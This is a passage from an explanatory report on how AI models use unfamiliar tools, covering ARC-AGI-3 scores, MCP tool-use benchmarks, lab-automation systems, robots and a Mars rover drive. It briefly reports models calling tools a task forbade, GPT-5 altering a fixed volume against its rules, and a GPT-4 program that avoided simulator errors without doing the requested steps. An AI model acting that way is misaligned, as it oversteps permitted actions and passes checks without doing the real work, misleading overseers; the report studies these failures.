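Scores rose quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest launch score in March, at 0.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November scores on the standard setup, quoting ARC Prize on OpenAI's model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and giving the figure for Anthropic's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% required an adapted setup.

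| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The model kept notes in its own shorthand. In one game, it wrote `rotate=(49,18)` to record which grid point to click for a rotation. The greenhouse model could similarly write down the unit for `duration`.

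Some of the rise may come from practice with similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code correctly when the prompt included neither the code nor the benchmark's name. The new scores are less likely to come from memory of particular games, since the foundation keeps the scored games private and made them different from the 25 public ones.

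### What the setup lets a model remember

The standard and adapted setups differ mainly in what the model retains from earlier turns. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

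The adapted setup that ARC Prize now reports does the same for GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't tell the model how to play, so coaching can't explain the jump from 62.7% to 99.9%. The model could evidently discover the rules of nearly every game, but its score on the standard setup was lower because it didn't retain them. ARC Prize still reports standard scores, partly because it thinks a sufficiently general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, possibly because it takes better notes.

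Harnesses with strategies for these games can raise scores greatly, but the gains may not carry over to other games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what had happened and plan with it. Their 99% is for the public games, which are easier, and they reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. Before launch, the foundation tested a harness from Duke University that had been developed on three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one unseen game but left it at 0% on another.

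A model may therefore score low with an unfamiliar tool only because the harness discarded what the model had learned. In safety testing, this could lead an evaluator to conclude that a model can't learn to operate an undocumented actuator, when the same model could do so in a product that keeps its reasoning.

### When a trial can't be undone

Mistakes do little harm in ARC-AGI-3, because a player who loses can restart and some games have an undo. Mistakes with the everyday functions in OpaqueToolsBench are similarly harmless, such as asking for the weather with the wrong inputs. Running the models on ARC-AGI-3 is still expensive. The run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

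Each trial call to an actuator changes something. The greenhouse model's four calls all watered the seedlings, which was fine because they needed water. If the tool had dosed fertiliser, a first call with the value 1 might have released a millilitre or a litre, and the fertiliser could not have been removed from the soil. Starting with a small value helps only if the model knows which values are small, and it doesn't when the unit is undocumented. Some tools, such as one that emails every customer, have no small setting.

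Gao and colleagues warn that ToolMaster's tendency to explore could be unsafe with tools that modify data, and they recommend safeguards or a sandbox. A model could practise safely on a simulated greenhouse, but building one requires someone who knows how the real equipment behaves, and that person could write the description instead. Guo and colleagues rewrite descriptions without trying the tools, which avoids harmful trials but can add limits the tools don't have. If a manual exists, the model can consult it after an error, as one did after using a wrong method name in a case from the section on laboratory equipment.

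Without a manual, the model can start with tools that only return information, and the harness can require a person's approval for the first call that moves anything. Testing a tool with deliberately invalid inputs is riskier. A negative `duration` might produce an error message with the allowed range, but a badly written control program might accept the value and leave the misters running.

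## Measuring success across many real tools

Many of the tests described so far give a model a short list of tools and score a single call. Real requests often take several calls, and a model can write each one correctly and still fail the task. Suppose the grower asks whether the seedlings will be safe tonight, and wants the model to act if not. The model is connected to the greenhouse server and to others for email, accounts and the weather. It has to find the forecast and the nursery thermometer among dozens of unrelated tools, then use both results to choose a vent opening. If the weather service times out, the model has to try again or look elsewhere. It also has to keep going until the vents have moved, rather than stop after reporting the forecast.

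### A thousand tasks on 36 services

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 such tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours on each task. The requests don't name any server, tool or input. Each task comes with 6 to 37 tools, about 15 on average. The model needs about four of them, and the rest are distractors that look plausible but don't help. Nearly every task (98.6%) needs tools from at least two servers.

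In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls. The user also wants the start date and locality of their own advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate, among those started between 2015 and 2023. The request mentions an online database but doesn't name it. The campaign records are in Notion, a note-keeping service, and the model has twelve tools. One finds research papers and two search Notion. The other nine do things like read Slack messages, look up web domains and read a separate memory store. The task is also tricky because three campaigns tie for the highest rate, at 15%.

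Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, shows two attempts on its leaderboard page. GLM-4.5 found the paper but searched for the campaigns in a data store that held only records about a construction company, and told the user it couldn't find them. GPT-5 found the Notion database and reported all three campaigns.

To score an answer, Bandi and colleagues split the correct answer into separate factual claims, between four and five on average. A language model acts as judge and checks the answer against one claim at a time, giving 1 if the answer covers the claim fully, 0.5 if it covers part of it and 0 if it misses it. For n claims with scores c₁ to cₙ,

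coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

An answer passes if its coverage, the points it earned divided by the points possible, is at least 75%. For example, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 add up to 2 out of a possible 4, so coverage is 50% and the answer fails. GLM-4.5 scored 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 on the advertising task, so its coverage was 40% and its answer failed.

This rule gives full credit for any route to the right answer, which is sensible when several tools can supply the same fact. It is also somewhat lenient, since an answer with four claims can meet the 75% threshold with one of them completely wrong. And because the judge sees only the final answer, a needless or harmful call along the way doesn't lower the score. Such calls hardly matter when the model is looking up a paper, but they would matter with a tool like `set_vent`.

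### Where the failures come from

The May 2026 version of the paper reports scores for 20 models, from 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2% for Meta's Muse Spark. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.2%. The order of the top three means little, because changing the judge moved individual models' scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points.

A language model then compared each of the roughly 6,900 failed attempts with a known solution and picked the main cause. It attributed 36.7% of the failures to problems with tool calls. Bandi and colleagues call the other 63.3% cognitive, meaning that the tested model misunderstood the task, stopped too soon or misused what the tools returned.

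| Main cause | Type | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | Cognitive | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | Cognitive | 15.1% |
| Combined the results wrongly | Cognitive | 12.0% |
| Called no tool | Tool | 10.5% |
| Didn't recover from an error | Tool | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | Tool | 9.0% |
| Misread a result | Cognitive | 7.6% |
| Wrote faulty inputs | Tool | 6.9% |
| Invented facts, faulty logic or ignored conditions | Cognitive | 9.9% |

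Choosing the wrong tool and writing faulty inputs, the two causes most closely tied to a tool's description, together account for 15.9% of failures. The models failed about 35% of all attempts, so only five or six attempts in a hundred failed mainly for one of these reasons. That is a low rate for models choosing among 15 tools, but the true figure may be higher, because the judge could name only one cause per failure and a poor description can also leave a model unable to recover from an error.

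Some models didn't use the tools. OpenAI's o3 Pro, which is strong at mathematics and coding, scored only 44.5%, and in 40% of its failures it called no tool. A low score like this is weak evidence that the model couldn't have used the tools.

Stopping too early has become much rarer in the newest models tested, but their scores have barely improved. It caused 36.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures but only 3.8% of Claude Opus 4.7's, a fall from about 8% of all tasks to under 1%. The overall failure rate fell only from 23.2% to 20.9%, partly because failures from combining results wrongly rose from about 2% of tasks to 5%. The newer model apparently finishes many tasks that the older one would have abandoned, but gets some of them wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 show a similar shift.

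### Scores before and after April 2026

Older MCP-Atlas scores are not comparable with these. In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. It then rescored every model on the leaderboard. Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* reports the earlier scores, with Claude Opus 4.5 in the lead at 62.3%. The same model scores 69.8% under the new rules, so comparing its old score with a newer model's new score would overstate the improvement by 7.5 points.

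By October 2026 the leaders were Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%, each with a margin of error of about two points. OpenAI's best entry was GPT-5.6 Sol at 81.8%, and the list did not yet include its GPT-6 models.

Parts of the leaderboard page are out of date. Its text still presents Claude Opus 4.5 as the top performer at 62.3%, and its summary gives 83.6% as the highest score, though its list includes higher ones. The page also keeps an older breakdown of failures, which attributes 47.5% to 68.5% of them to tool usage, depending on the model. In the May paper, that share is 36.7% across all models. A reader who relied on the old breakdown would conclude that calling tools was still the main difficulty.

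### Succeeding every time

The grower needs the vents closed on every cold night, not on most of them. A benchmark can reflect this by giving a model several attempts at each task and counting the task as solved only if all of them succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k succeed is

pᵏ

A model that succeeds at a nightly task 80% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of succeeding three nights in a row and an 11% chance of succeeding ten nights in a row. Even a model that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 74% chance of getting through a month without a mistake.

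*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks drawn from 121 MCP servers, and required a model to succeed in all three attempts at a task. To create a task, an agent pursues a goal on the live servers. If it succeeds, a language model turns the record of its calls into a list of effects that any correct solution must produce. For example, one task is to compare the finances of Apple, Microsoft and Google, and a solution must fetch a year of share prices using either of two tools. The scoring program checks for these effects and doesn't grade the wording of the answer.

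The models being tested receive the recorded results instead of contacting the live servers, so they all face the same conditions. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated a sample of the recorded calls on the live servers, only 33% of the calls that completed returned the same result as before. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. A benchmark that uses live services can therefore get harder or easier without anyone changing the benchmark.

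Scores ranged from 7.2% for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, to 51.2% for Qwen3.7-Max. Thirty-one percent of the tasks were not solved by any model. Average scores fell as the chains of calls got longer, from 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools to 23% on those that needed three or four and 13% on those that needed five or more.

The top score matches the 51% calculated above, but Qwen3.7-Max reached it by succeeding on 58.9% of its attempts rather than 80%. If those successes had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have solved only about 20% of the tasks on all three attempts (0.589³). The actual figure is much higher because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. When one attempt succeeded, the other two also did 87% of the time. For anyone deploying a model, a few trial runs of a particular job are therefore fairly good evidence about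 later runs. The model would probably be less consistent with live services, though, because the recorded results used in this test never change.

The benchmark's scores are low partly because most of the models it tested are small. Anthropic's only entry is Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's is GPT-5.4 mini, and 16 of the 24 models can run on a single graphics processor. So 51% isn't the limit of what models could do in July 2026, when the paper appeared.

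The scoring is also strict. Annotators reviewed attempts by the strongest of those 16 models, with more than one reviewer for some, and approved 74% of the attempts in their reviews, while the scoring program had approved 53%. When the program approved an attempt, the reviewers agreed 95% of the time. In addition, 104 tasks required effects that even the recorded solution hadn't fully produced. Leaving these tasks out raised every model's score by about six points without changing the ranking.

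The recorded results also disadvantage models that learn by trying things. A call that doesn't closely match one in the recording returns an error, even if it would have worked on the real server. In the misting example, a model would have learned nothing about the undocumented `duration` input from a test call unless the original agent had made a similar one.

Kamiński and colleagues also recorded how often models called tools that a task forbade, such as one that deletes data. In 8,496 attempts where such a tool was available, models called it 75 times, or 0.9%. The rate was low even for weak models. This rate covers only mistakes during ordinary requests, and a model with a reason to use the forbidden tool might behave differently. Even 0.9% would be too high for equipment that a model operates hundreds of times a day if a single wrong call could cause lasting damage.

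### Finding a tool in a large catalogue

In the main test, Kamiński and colleagues always gave the model the tools a task needed, plus eight distractors. A company's catalogue may hold more than a thousand tools, and their descriptions would take up a lot of the model's input. A common solution is tool search, where the harness keeps the full catalogue and shows the model only the tools that seem relevant.

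To measure the effect, Kamiński and colleagues took 150 of the tasks and placed the tools in a catalogue of 1,168. A search program converted the user's request and each tool's name and description into lists of numbers, then gave the model the tools whose numbers were closest to the request's. The table gives single-attempt results for MiniMax-M3, the only model also tested with every tool in its input.

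| Tools in the model's input | Tasks with all the needed tools present | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Short list that includes the needed tools | 100% | 44.0% |
| 4 closest matches | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| 8 closest matches | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| 16 closest matches | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| 32 closest matches | 75.3% | 36.7% |
| All 1,168 tools | 100% | 36.0% |

The model's completion rate was 20 points lower with eight search results than with the short list, but only 8 points lower with all 1,168 tools in its input. Leaving out needed tools did more harm than including irrelevant ones. Across the four models in this experiment, only one of 1,905 attempts succeeded when the search had left out a needed tool. Each completion rate has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the ranking of the last few rows is uncertain, but the gap between the short list and a search that returns few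 results is too large to be chance.

Search also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the four models, from 16.7 points with the short list to 6.0 points with four search results. An evaluator who tests a strong model with a weak search program may therefore underrate the model considerably.

This search ran on the user's own words, which often don't resemble the description of the right tool. The grower asks whether the seedlings will be safe tonight, without mentioning vents or wind, so `set_vent` could rank well below a tool for ordering seeds. A model that could write its own search, read the results and search again would probably do better. It could work out that cold air enters through the roof and search for a way to close it.

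Evidence on distractors is mixed. Kamiński and colleagues varied the share of look-alike tools in the list, including tools with the same name on a different server, and scores stayed about the same. In an older benchmark, *MCP-Universe*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) first connected only the servers relevant to each task, then seven servers with 94 tools for every task. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map and route questions fell from 22% to 11%, or from ten tasks to five. This drop could partly be chance, but GPT-4.1 also did worse in two other subjects. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle a long list better.

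### Rules that the description leaves out

Luo and colleagues also describe what they call the unknown-tools challenge, in which a model doesn't know how a server's tools behave. For example, a request for a share price from a Yahoo Finance server needs different start and end dates. Models often gave the same date for both, which would be a natural way to ask for one day, and the call failed. Like the names of the greenhouse zones, this requirement is a local fact, but here general knowledge suggests the wrong answer.

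The benchmark has 231 tasks on 11 servers, and ordinary programs check the results. GPT-5 did best, completing 43.7% of the tasks. They are harder than typical requests because Luo and colleagues replaced any that a model could do easily without the servers or could reliably solve within five tries.

They then let two models explore a server's tools freely before receiving the task. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 55% to 62.5% on finance tasks, and GPT-4.1 rose from 23% to 31% on tasks in a web browser. But GPT-4.1 didn't improve on finance tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse on browser tasks. Each gain was only three extra tasks out of about 40, so the experiment is too small to show whether exploring helps. OpaqueToolsBench and ToolMaster, from the previous section, are better evidence that it does.

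In personal applications, a model may also have to discover facts about the user's account, in addition to the rules of the tool. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 tasks that involve services such as Slack, the office platform Lark and the social network Rednote. The requests omit details that people tend to leave out but that a model could find with the tools. In one task, the user wants a colleague named Zhao to host a meeting. The tool that creates the meeting needs Zhao's internal user ID, which the model can get by looking up Zhao's phone number with another tool. Weaker models put the phone number where the ID should go, or made up an ID. In another task, the user wants to send a polite message to a supervisor whose account is on Lark. The model sent it to an invented recipient on a different platform.

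The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, earned an average of 38.7% of the marks available for the steps of each task. It scored above 80% on only one task in ten. These scores are out of date, since most of the models compared are from 2025. A message sent to the wrong person is still a good example of a valid call that has the wrong effect.

Real accounts contain private data, so Wang and colleagues built working imitations of the services. They made both valid and deliberately faulty calls to the real servers, recorded the responses and had a language model write a program that reproduced them. They also had it write a version from the documentation alone. On 50 recorded Lark calls, half of which had failed, the program based on real responses correctly accepted or rejected 94%. The program based on documentation was right on 58%, when guessing would get about 50%. Some of those errors may come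 from the language model that wrote the program. Still, the documentation evidently left out many of the rules that decide whether a call works, and a model relying on it to use Lark would have to discover them through errors.

Longer guidance helped in some cases. Wang and colleagues wrote skills that explained the tools of Lark and Rednote in more detail. On the Lark tasks, these skills raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 27.7% to 33.0% and Qwen3-235B's from 20.2% to 29.3%. On the Rednote tasks, Qwen3-235B's score rose by 11 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by three.

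### How new these tools are

These benchmarks are better tests of long jobs than of unfamiliar tools. MCP-Atlas includes GitHub, Slack, Notion, Google Maps and Wikipedia, all of which appear throughout the public web. Bandi and colleagues selected servers partly because they were stable and well documented. This makes the test fair, but it also makes the servers likely to have appeared in models' training. Some models have also been trained on close copies of these services, as Kimi K3 was with Slack and Notion.

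The tasks do contain something new. Training on Notion wouldn't tell a model which advertising campaign did best in a private database, and few models will have practised that question with the same twelve tools. A high score on MCP-Atlas is therefore good evidence that a model can plan a job across several services and find facts it didn't know, but weaker evidence that it could do so through an interface it has never seen. Most of these tools rank below the grower's private `set_vent` on the grades of novelty set out earlier.

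The tasks may not stay new to models either, because half of the MCP-Atlas tasks are public, along with their answers and worked solutions. The other half are private. Nineteen of the 20 models scored higher on the public half, by an average of 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. The public tasks may be easier. That wouldn't readily explain why the gap varies by developer, but there are only a few models from each. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of memorisation.

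Familiar tool names probably help too, as the renaming test by Qi and colleagues suggests. Running the MCP-Atlas tasks with the tools renamed and their descriptions unchanged would show how much of an 88% score depends on recognising names like `slack_channels_list`.

The servers in DynamicMCPBench are more varied. They include many for the laws of individual countries, which are probably much less familiar to models than GitHub. The software is also designed to generate tasks for anyone's own servers, including private ones, although Kamiński and colleagues haven't tested it on those. The grower could use it to find out how well a model runs the greenhouse from the descriptions alone, if the trials ran on a simulation. But the software keeps a task only if its exploring agent has already completed it. If a tool were described so poorly that no agent could work out how to use it, the tasks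 that needed it would be left out of the test, and the model's score would be too high.

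## Putting laboratory equipment and robots under a model's control

Most of the services in those benchmarks store or return information, so a test can stop at the model's final answer. With laboratory equipment, a call can pass every software check and the experiment can still fail. How much of the machine the model controls also matters. In some well-known cases the model writes the machine's program, while in others it fills in a form and software written by people does the rest.

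### Coscientist and the heater-shaker

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, built Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 plans and runs chemistry experiments. The central model, called the Planner, has four commands:

- `GOOGLE` sends a question to another language model, which searches the web, reads pages and returns an answer.
- `PYTHON` runs code for calculations, in an isolated environment so that bad code can't harm the user's computer.
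- `DOCUMENTATION` finds and summarises the relevant parts of an equipment manual.
- `EXPERIMENT` runs a program on the equipment, or returns a procedure for a person to carry out.

The main equipment was the Opentrons OT-2, a robot that runs Python programs and moves measured amounts of liquid between small wells. Boiko and colleagues put the "Getting Started" page of its manual in the Planner's input and made the rest searchable. The search matched the Planner's query to sections of the manual, much as Kamiński and colleagues later matched requests to tools in a large catalogue.

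In simple trials without web access, Coscientist turned requests such as colouring every other line of a plate into programs that the robot carried out accurately. In a harder trial, it was also given a command for an instrument that measures how much light each well absorbs. Three of a plate's 96 wells held red, yellow and blue liquid, and Coscientist had to work out which colour was where. It prepared small samples, requested measurements and wrote code to analyse them. It got the right answer, but only after a person prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light.

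The heater-shaker trial is the best test of an unfamiliar tool. The heater-shaker is an add-on for the OT-2 that warms and shakes a plate, and Opentrons released it after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have learned its commands in training. Boiko and colleagues asked for two standard reactions, Suzuki–Miyaura and Sonogashira, which use a palladium catalyst to join molecules. One plate held the ingredients, and an empty one sat on the heater-shaker. The trial went as follows:

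1. Coscientist searched the web for the usual conditions and proportions. About half the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia.
2. It chose suitable ingredients for each reaction. Across repeated runs its choices varied, but it never made a chemical mistake, such as putting phenylboronic acid in the Sonogashira reaction.
3. It calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot.
4. The program used a wrong method name for the heater-shaker.
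5. Coscientist searched the manual and corrected the program.
6. The corrected program ran, and chemical analysis found the target product of each reaction.

The mistake makes the result more convincing, because it shows that the right name came from the manual rather than from the model's training. Most of the rest came from general knowledge of chemistry and programming. The heater-shaker was also the only new part of an interface that was otherwise public, and Opentrons publishes example scripts along with its documentation, so this may not be strict zero-shot use. Boiko and colleagues describe one corrected program and don't give a success rate.

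People moved the plates by hand, although Boiko and colleagues say that no person made any decisions during the experiment.

### A laboratory language GPT-4 didn't know

Boiko and colleagues also tried a less familiar interface, Emerald Cloud Lab's own Symbolic Lab Language, which remote customers use to specify experiments for the company to run. Emerald employed one of the paper's authors. According to the paper, GPT-4 didn't know the language, but the company has guides to it on its website, so a little of it may have been in the training data.

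When Coscientist had a guide to all the available functions, it picked the right one for every task. To write the code, it needed the chosen function's full documentation. A separate copy of GPT-4 first shortened this documentation but kept the code in it. Coscientist could also search a catalogue of 1,110 samples to find out what the laboratory had.

In the test on real equipment, Coscientist wrote code for `ExperimentHPLC`, a function that separates the substances in a liquid sample, in this case a caffeine standard. Emerald ran the code successfully, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the caffeine. The model controlled only part of the experiment because Emerald's software selected many of the settings, including the column and the liquids that carry the sample through it.

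To detect the bubble, the model would have needed the measurements and enough experience to recognise a bubble in them. A message that the code had run wouldn't have revealed it. Boiko and colleagues conclude that cloud laboratories need automated quality control.

### Programs that pass a simulator

Inagaki, Kato and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, measured how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write a program for the OT-2 to replace the liquid in which cells grow. One request listed every step and the exact labware, while the other gave only the goal and general descriptions of the labware, such as "6 well plate". A simulator ran each program. If the program failed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five attempts in total.

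| Request | Model | Sessions | Passed on first attempt | Passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Every step | GPT-4 | 22 | 59% | 95% |
| Goal only | GPT-3.5 | 12 | 0% | 17% |
| Goal only | GPT-4 | 17 | 18% | 71% |

Some GPT-4 sessions ended early because OpenAI's service was busy. Excluding those sessions, GPT-4's success rates within five attempts were 100% and 92%. GPT-4 could usually repair its own program, but it seldom got the program right the first time when given only a goal.

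This experiment provides little evidence about how well models use new tools. Inagaki and colleagues describe no manual in the model's input, so the models were apparently writing from memory. The programs repeatedly specified a version of the interface that didn't match the robot's software, which fits that explanation. General knowledge of biology also helped. Given only the goal, GPT-4 washed the cells with one of the listed solutions and used another as the fresh liquid, though the request didn't explain what either was for.

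The simulator also can't check whether a program does the right experiment. When Inagaki and colleagues tried a longer procedure for testing whether cells were alive, the resulting program ran without errors. They read it closely and found that it only avoided the errors and didn't carry out the steps they had asked for.

In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a model's procedures with an expert's, step by step. Their system plans experiments for a larger liquid-handling robot called the Big Kahuna. The system's instructions describe the available vials and the robot's limits, give formatting rules with examples, and include practical advice such as capping volatile solvents. The models write the steps in a simple format, and mostly conventional code converts these into the robot's own file format, which is long and leaves little room for error.

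The researchers tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, with ten runs of each. The best version scored about 0.87 for its choice of steps, measured by F1 as in the cloud-command test. Versions that used o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, made far smaller errors in chemical amounts than versions that used GPT-4o. Both models are old, so current ones would probably do better.

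The models often left out heating, stirring or capping. They also left out the required cooling to 25°C afterwards about half the time when the request didn't mention it, but almost never when it did. Panapitiya and colleagues attribute some of the omissions to gaps in the system's instructions, which lacked details such as suitable shaker speeds. An expert engineer who worked with the system also overlooked some missing stirring commands.

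Another error came from a well-formed tool call. A calculation tool needed the name "28% ammonia" to work out the solution's strength, but the model entered only "ammonia", so the recipe used the wrong strength.

All five experiments ran in simulation, but the researchers ran only the two simplest on the robot itself.

### What GPT-5 controlled in the protein experiments

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks worked on a much larger scale. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that tested over 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and other ingredients, without living cells. The test protein glows green, which makes it easy to measure.

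The full report, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each well of a plate. A schema fixed the plate's layout, the controls, the number of repeats and the permitted volumes, and a program rejected designs that broke these rules. Other software converted the accepted designs into instructions for the machines. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols, and the researchers deliberately didn't ask GPT-5 to write any.

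The project therefore shows that a model can use a large automated laboratory through a carefully built interface, but not that it can learn to run the machines from their manuals. GPT-5's role was like choosing values for `percent_open` thousands of times in the greenhouse example, using a `set_vent` function that somebody else had written.

Smith and colleagues call the first round "zero-shot" because GPT-5 had no example recipes or earlier results. Here the term refers to the recipes rather than the equipment. The model still had to propose mixtures using general knowledge from its training. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American, in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, that it was somewhat surprising that the early mixtures produced any protein at all. GPT-5 also suggested several useful ingredients before the researchers gave it a paper that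 had already used them.

The cost per gram fell from $698 with that paper's recipe to $422, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. Before the fourth of the six rounds, the researchers gave GPT-5 the paper, web access and data analysis tools, and they also improved the DNA and the cell extract. Performance then jumped, but because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the overall improvement was due to GPT-5.

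Smith and colleagues compared their result with the published recipe rather than with a conventional optimisation program using the same laboratory. Boiko and colleagues had made that kind of comparison on a small scale. They had GPT-4 choose reaction conditions up to 20 times from published data, and scored each choice as

A = (y − ȳ) / (y_max − ȳ)

where y is the yield of the chosen reaction, ȳ is the average yield and y_max is the highest. A score of 0 is no better than a random choice, and 1 is the best possible. GPT-4 scored higher than a standard optimisation method, but all the yields came from a table, so the test involved no equipment.

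The headline figure of 36,000 covers the whole project. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in the six rounds that GPT-5 designed. People prepared and loaded the materials, changed ingredient solutions that were hard to dispense, and tested the best recipes in tubes by hand. The $422 figure comes from those hand-run tests.

Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. On one, GPT-5's code converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only sugars. On the other, GPT-5 changed a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, which made the total too large. Scientific American describes what is probably the same incident, in which GPT-5 set the amount of water to a negative number and technicians ran the experiment anyway with a larger total volume. Smith and colleagues then added a rule to prevent this. The error rate was low partly because the checking program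 screened out faulty designs, and the researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail. The program can only catch errors that its rules cover.

### Robots and a Mars rover

A humanoid robot has more moving parts than a liquid handler, but people have written a great deal about how human bodies move. *From Text to Motion* (Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami, 2023) used this knowledge to control Alter3, a robot with 43 air-powered joints. GPT-4 first turned a request such as "take a selfie" into about ten lines describing the movement. Given a second prompt, it then turned those lines into code that set the joints.

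The researchers gave GPT-4 a numbered list of the robot's joints and explained what each joint's values meant. For joint 4, the eyes, 255 was closed and 0 was open. GPT-4 couldn't have known these details without the list, but it already knew that people smile for a selfie. The prompts also included worked examples, such as code for drinking tea. The 2023 paper calls the method zero-shot, but Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami call it few-shot in the journal version, *From text to motion* (2025), which is more accurate because the model was given examples.

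In the later version, 124 people rated videos of nine movements on a scale of 1 to 5. The selfie averaged 2.7 and pretending to be a ghost averaged 3.4. As a group, the nine movements scored significantly higher than random ones. One of them was drinking tea, so at least that movement had a close example in the prompt. GPT-4 received no camera images or joint readings during these trials, so it couldn't check how high it had raised a hand, and a person had to tell it what to change. After such feedback, a performance of playing metal music scored 4.2.

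By 2026 models were doing more precise work with robot arms. *HexaShell* (2026) describes a harness in which GPT-6 Astra controls arms by writing code. The model gets a programming interface, a prompt describing the robot's surroundings and, optionally, about a page of guidance for a particular task. The table gives success rates on four simulated benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No task guidance | With task guidance |
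|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 69.9% | 85.0% |
| RoboCasa365 | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 78.3% | 96.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 82.2% | 96.8% |

On real two-armed robots, the system succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts across nine tasks. Of these robot results, those in the column without guidance come closest to showing how well a model can work from a written description of the interface alone, and success rates of 59% to 82% are impressive for that. Adding the page of guidance raised the rates by 15 to 26 percentage points, so the general description evidently left out a lot that mattered for particular tasks. Each new robot or simulator also needs an adapter of 350 to 1,450 lines of code, which gives the model a familiar set of commands instead of the machine's own.

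A model's success with a robot arm depends partly on the commands it is given. A single command to grasp a cup leaves the model much less to work out than separate commands for each joint. *CaP-X* (2026) presents a benchmark that varies how high-level the commands are and whether the model gets examples of them. According to *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), CaP-X showed that higher-level commands help small models most. A success is therefore hard to interpret without the list of commands the model had.

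The drives that Claude planned for NASA's Perseverance rover involved much more preparation. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude studied orbital images and slope data, then chose the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed specifically for Mars rovers.

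Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. This probably included a good deal about how to plan a route, so Claude wasn't working from a description of the rover's interface alone. The rover also has its own system for avoiding obstacles between waypoints.

Engineers checked the commands in a simulation that modelled over 500,000 variables, then made a few small changes. The drivers adjusted the route through one narrow stretch, where images taken from the ground showed sand ripples more clearly. Anthropic says Claude hadn't seen those images, but NASA JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Seeing the ripples clearly matters because sand can end a mission. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

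### Physical facts that a description leaves out

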